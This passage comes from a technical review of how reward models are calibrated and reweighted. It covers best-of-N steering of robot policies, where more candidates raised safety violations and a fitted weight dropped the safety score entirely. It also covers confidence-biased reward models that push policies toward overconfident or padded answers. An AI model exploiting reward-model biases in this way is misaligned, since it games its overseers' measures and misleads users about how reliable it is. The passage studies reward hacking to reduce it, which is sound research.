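When a proxy combines several scores, a developer can correct its ranking of responses by changing the scores' weights. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) do this with a small set of prompts for which the gold reward is known. Their method samples several responses to each prompt and gives each response a selection probability that grows exponentially with its weighted score. It then adjusts the weights to maximize the average gold reward of the selected responses. A weight can become negative if its score tends to be higher for bad responses.

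Wang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean fitting the weight given to each reward model's score, although this does not aim for accurate probabilities. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes how sharply the method favors high scores, while changing their ratio can also change the ranking. In tests on visual questions and math problems, fitted weights made selection more robust to reward model errors while maintaining performance.

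*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to robots. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, proposed N short sequences of actions, and a simulator predicted the outcome of each. The proxy reward was the average of a safety score and a task-progress score. The researchers then added errors to this simulator and used an unaltered copy to calculate the gold reward.

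One error made the simulated arm respond too strongly to commands. With this error, increasing N from 30 to 75 lowered the rate of safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18% in a group of difficult tasks near human hands. With fitted weights and a softer selection rule, safe completion rose from 80% to 86% over the same range, and violations fell from 6% to 4%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from only 50 attempts.

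The benefit did not extend to the full set of tasks. The table compares the original and fitted weights at N = 75, both with soft selection.

| Simulator error | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too responsive | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Arm not responsive enough | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Noise in object positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

With noisy object positions, the fitted safety weight was zero because ignoring the safety score gave the highest expected gold reward on the saved decisions. Violations then rose slightly. Maximizing average reward can therefore remove a safeguard whose measurements are unreliable, even when half of the gold reward is for safety.

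Fitting also changed how sharply the rule favored high scores. For the overly responsive arm, a 0.01 advantage in predicted task progress made an action about 33 times as likely to be selected under the original weights but only 7 times as likely under the fitted ones. For the other arm error, the factor fell from 26 to 2.4. Softer selection may explain part of the benefit in the first case and, because it was too soft, part of the harm in the second. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the relative weights.

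Reweighting could not correct some errors. When object positions were noisy, the researchers considered only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe selections still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, because a larger pool contained more dangerous actions that looked safe. A "safe" prediction thus became less reliable among the actions that selection favored.

### Rewards for accurate statements of confidence

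*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* changes rewards for a different purpose, which is to make the policy state its confidence accurately. In its experiments, reward models scored the same response higher when it ended with a high confidence rating, whether the response was good or bad. Reinforcement learning on these scores would therefore teach a policy to sound certain.

One remedy fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward to

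r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score without the confidence statement, the average is taken over recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, a response with a score of 3 earns 3.8 when the policy states 90% confidence and 2.2 when it states 10%. Both remedies can change which of two responses earns more.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with ordinary PPO had an expected calibration error of 17.3% on a set of common-sense questions. Training with the fine-tuned reward model lowered this to 12.1%, and training with the adjusted reward lowered it to 4.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, and scores on a general chatbot benchmark changed little.

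These ECE figures describe the confidence the policy states in its answers. The experiments did not measure how well the reward model's margins matched human preferences, or track gold reward as optimization increased. They show that removing a particular bias can stop a policy from exploiting it, much as the length correction does. A policy that states its confidence accurately could still write padded or evasive answers to get a higher score from the same reward model.

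Even the improvement in stated confidence is limited. The chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one was 58% with both ordinary PPO and the adjusted reward. The lower ECE therefore came mainly from a better overall level of confidence, not from getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The adjusted reward also gives no incentive for intermediate confidence. It is linear in s, so the policy maximizes it by stating 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise.

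### Separating the three explanations

Several successful transformations discard the information that pairwise calibration depends on. Quantiles replace the margins with ranks, and grouping puts a gap of 1 between neighboring groups whether judges would prefer the better group slightly or overwhelmingly. PAR uses the implied probabilities, but steeper versions also worked, and they cannot all be calibrated. The length correction improved policies through the ranking alone. None of these experiments isolates a benefit from matching confidence to accuracy.

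An experiment could isolate the effect of calibration by starting with one reward model and changing one property at a time. Best-of-N would show the effect of correcting the ranking. Measuring the effects of confidence and bounded rewards would require reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty tuned separately for each version. Without that tuning, dividing the scores by a constant would look like an improvement whenever the original penalty was too weak.

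The effects of calibrating a reward model and bounding its rewards are hard to separate when the model is overconfident at high scores, as in the experiments with PAR. Correcting the overconfidence shrinks the largest margins, which also weakens the incentive to pursue them. An underconfident reward model would provide a clearer test, because calibrating it would widen the margins and strengthen that incentive, while a bound would weaken it. The calibrated model should resist overoptimization better than the original if matching confidence to accuracy protects the policy, but worse if the protection comes from limiting the incentive.
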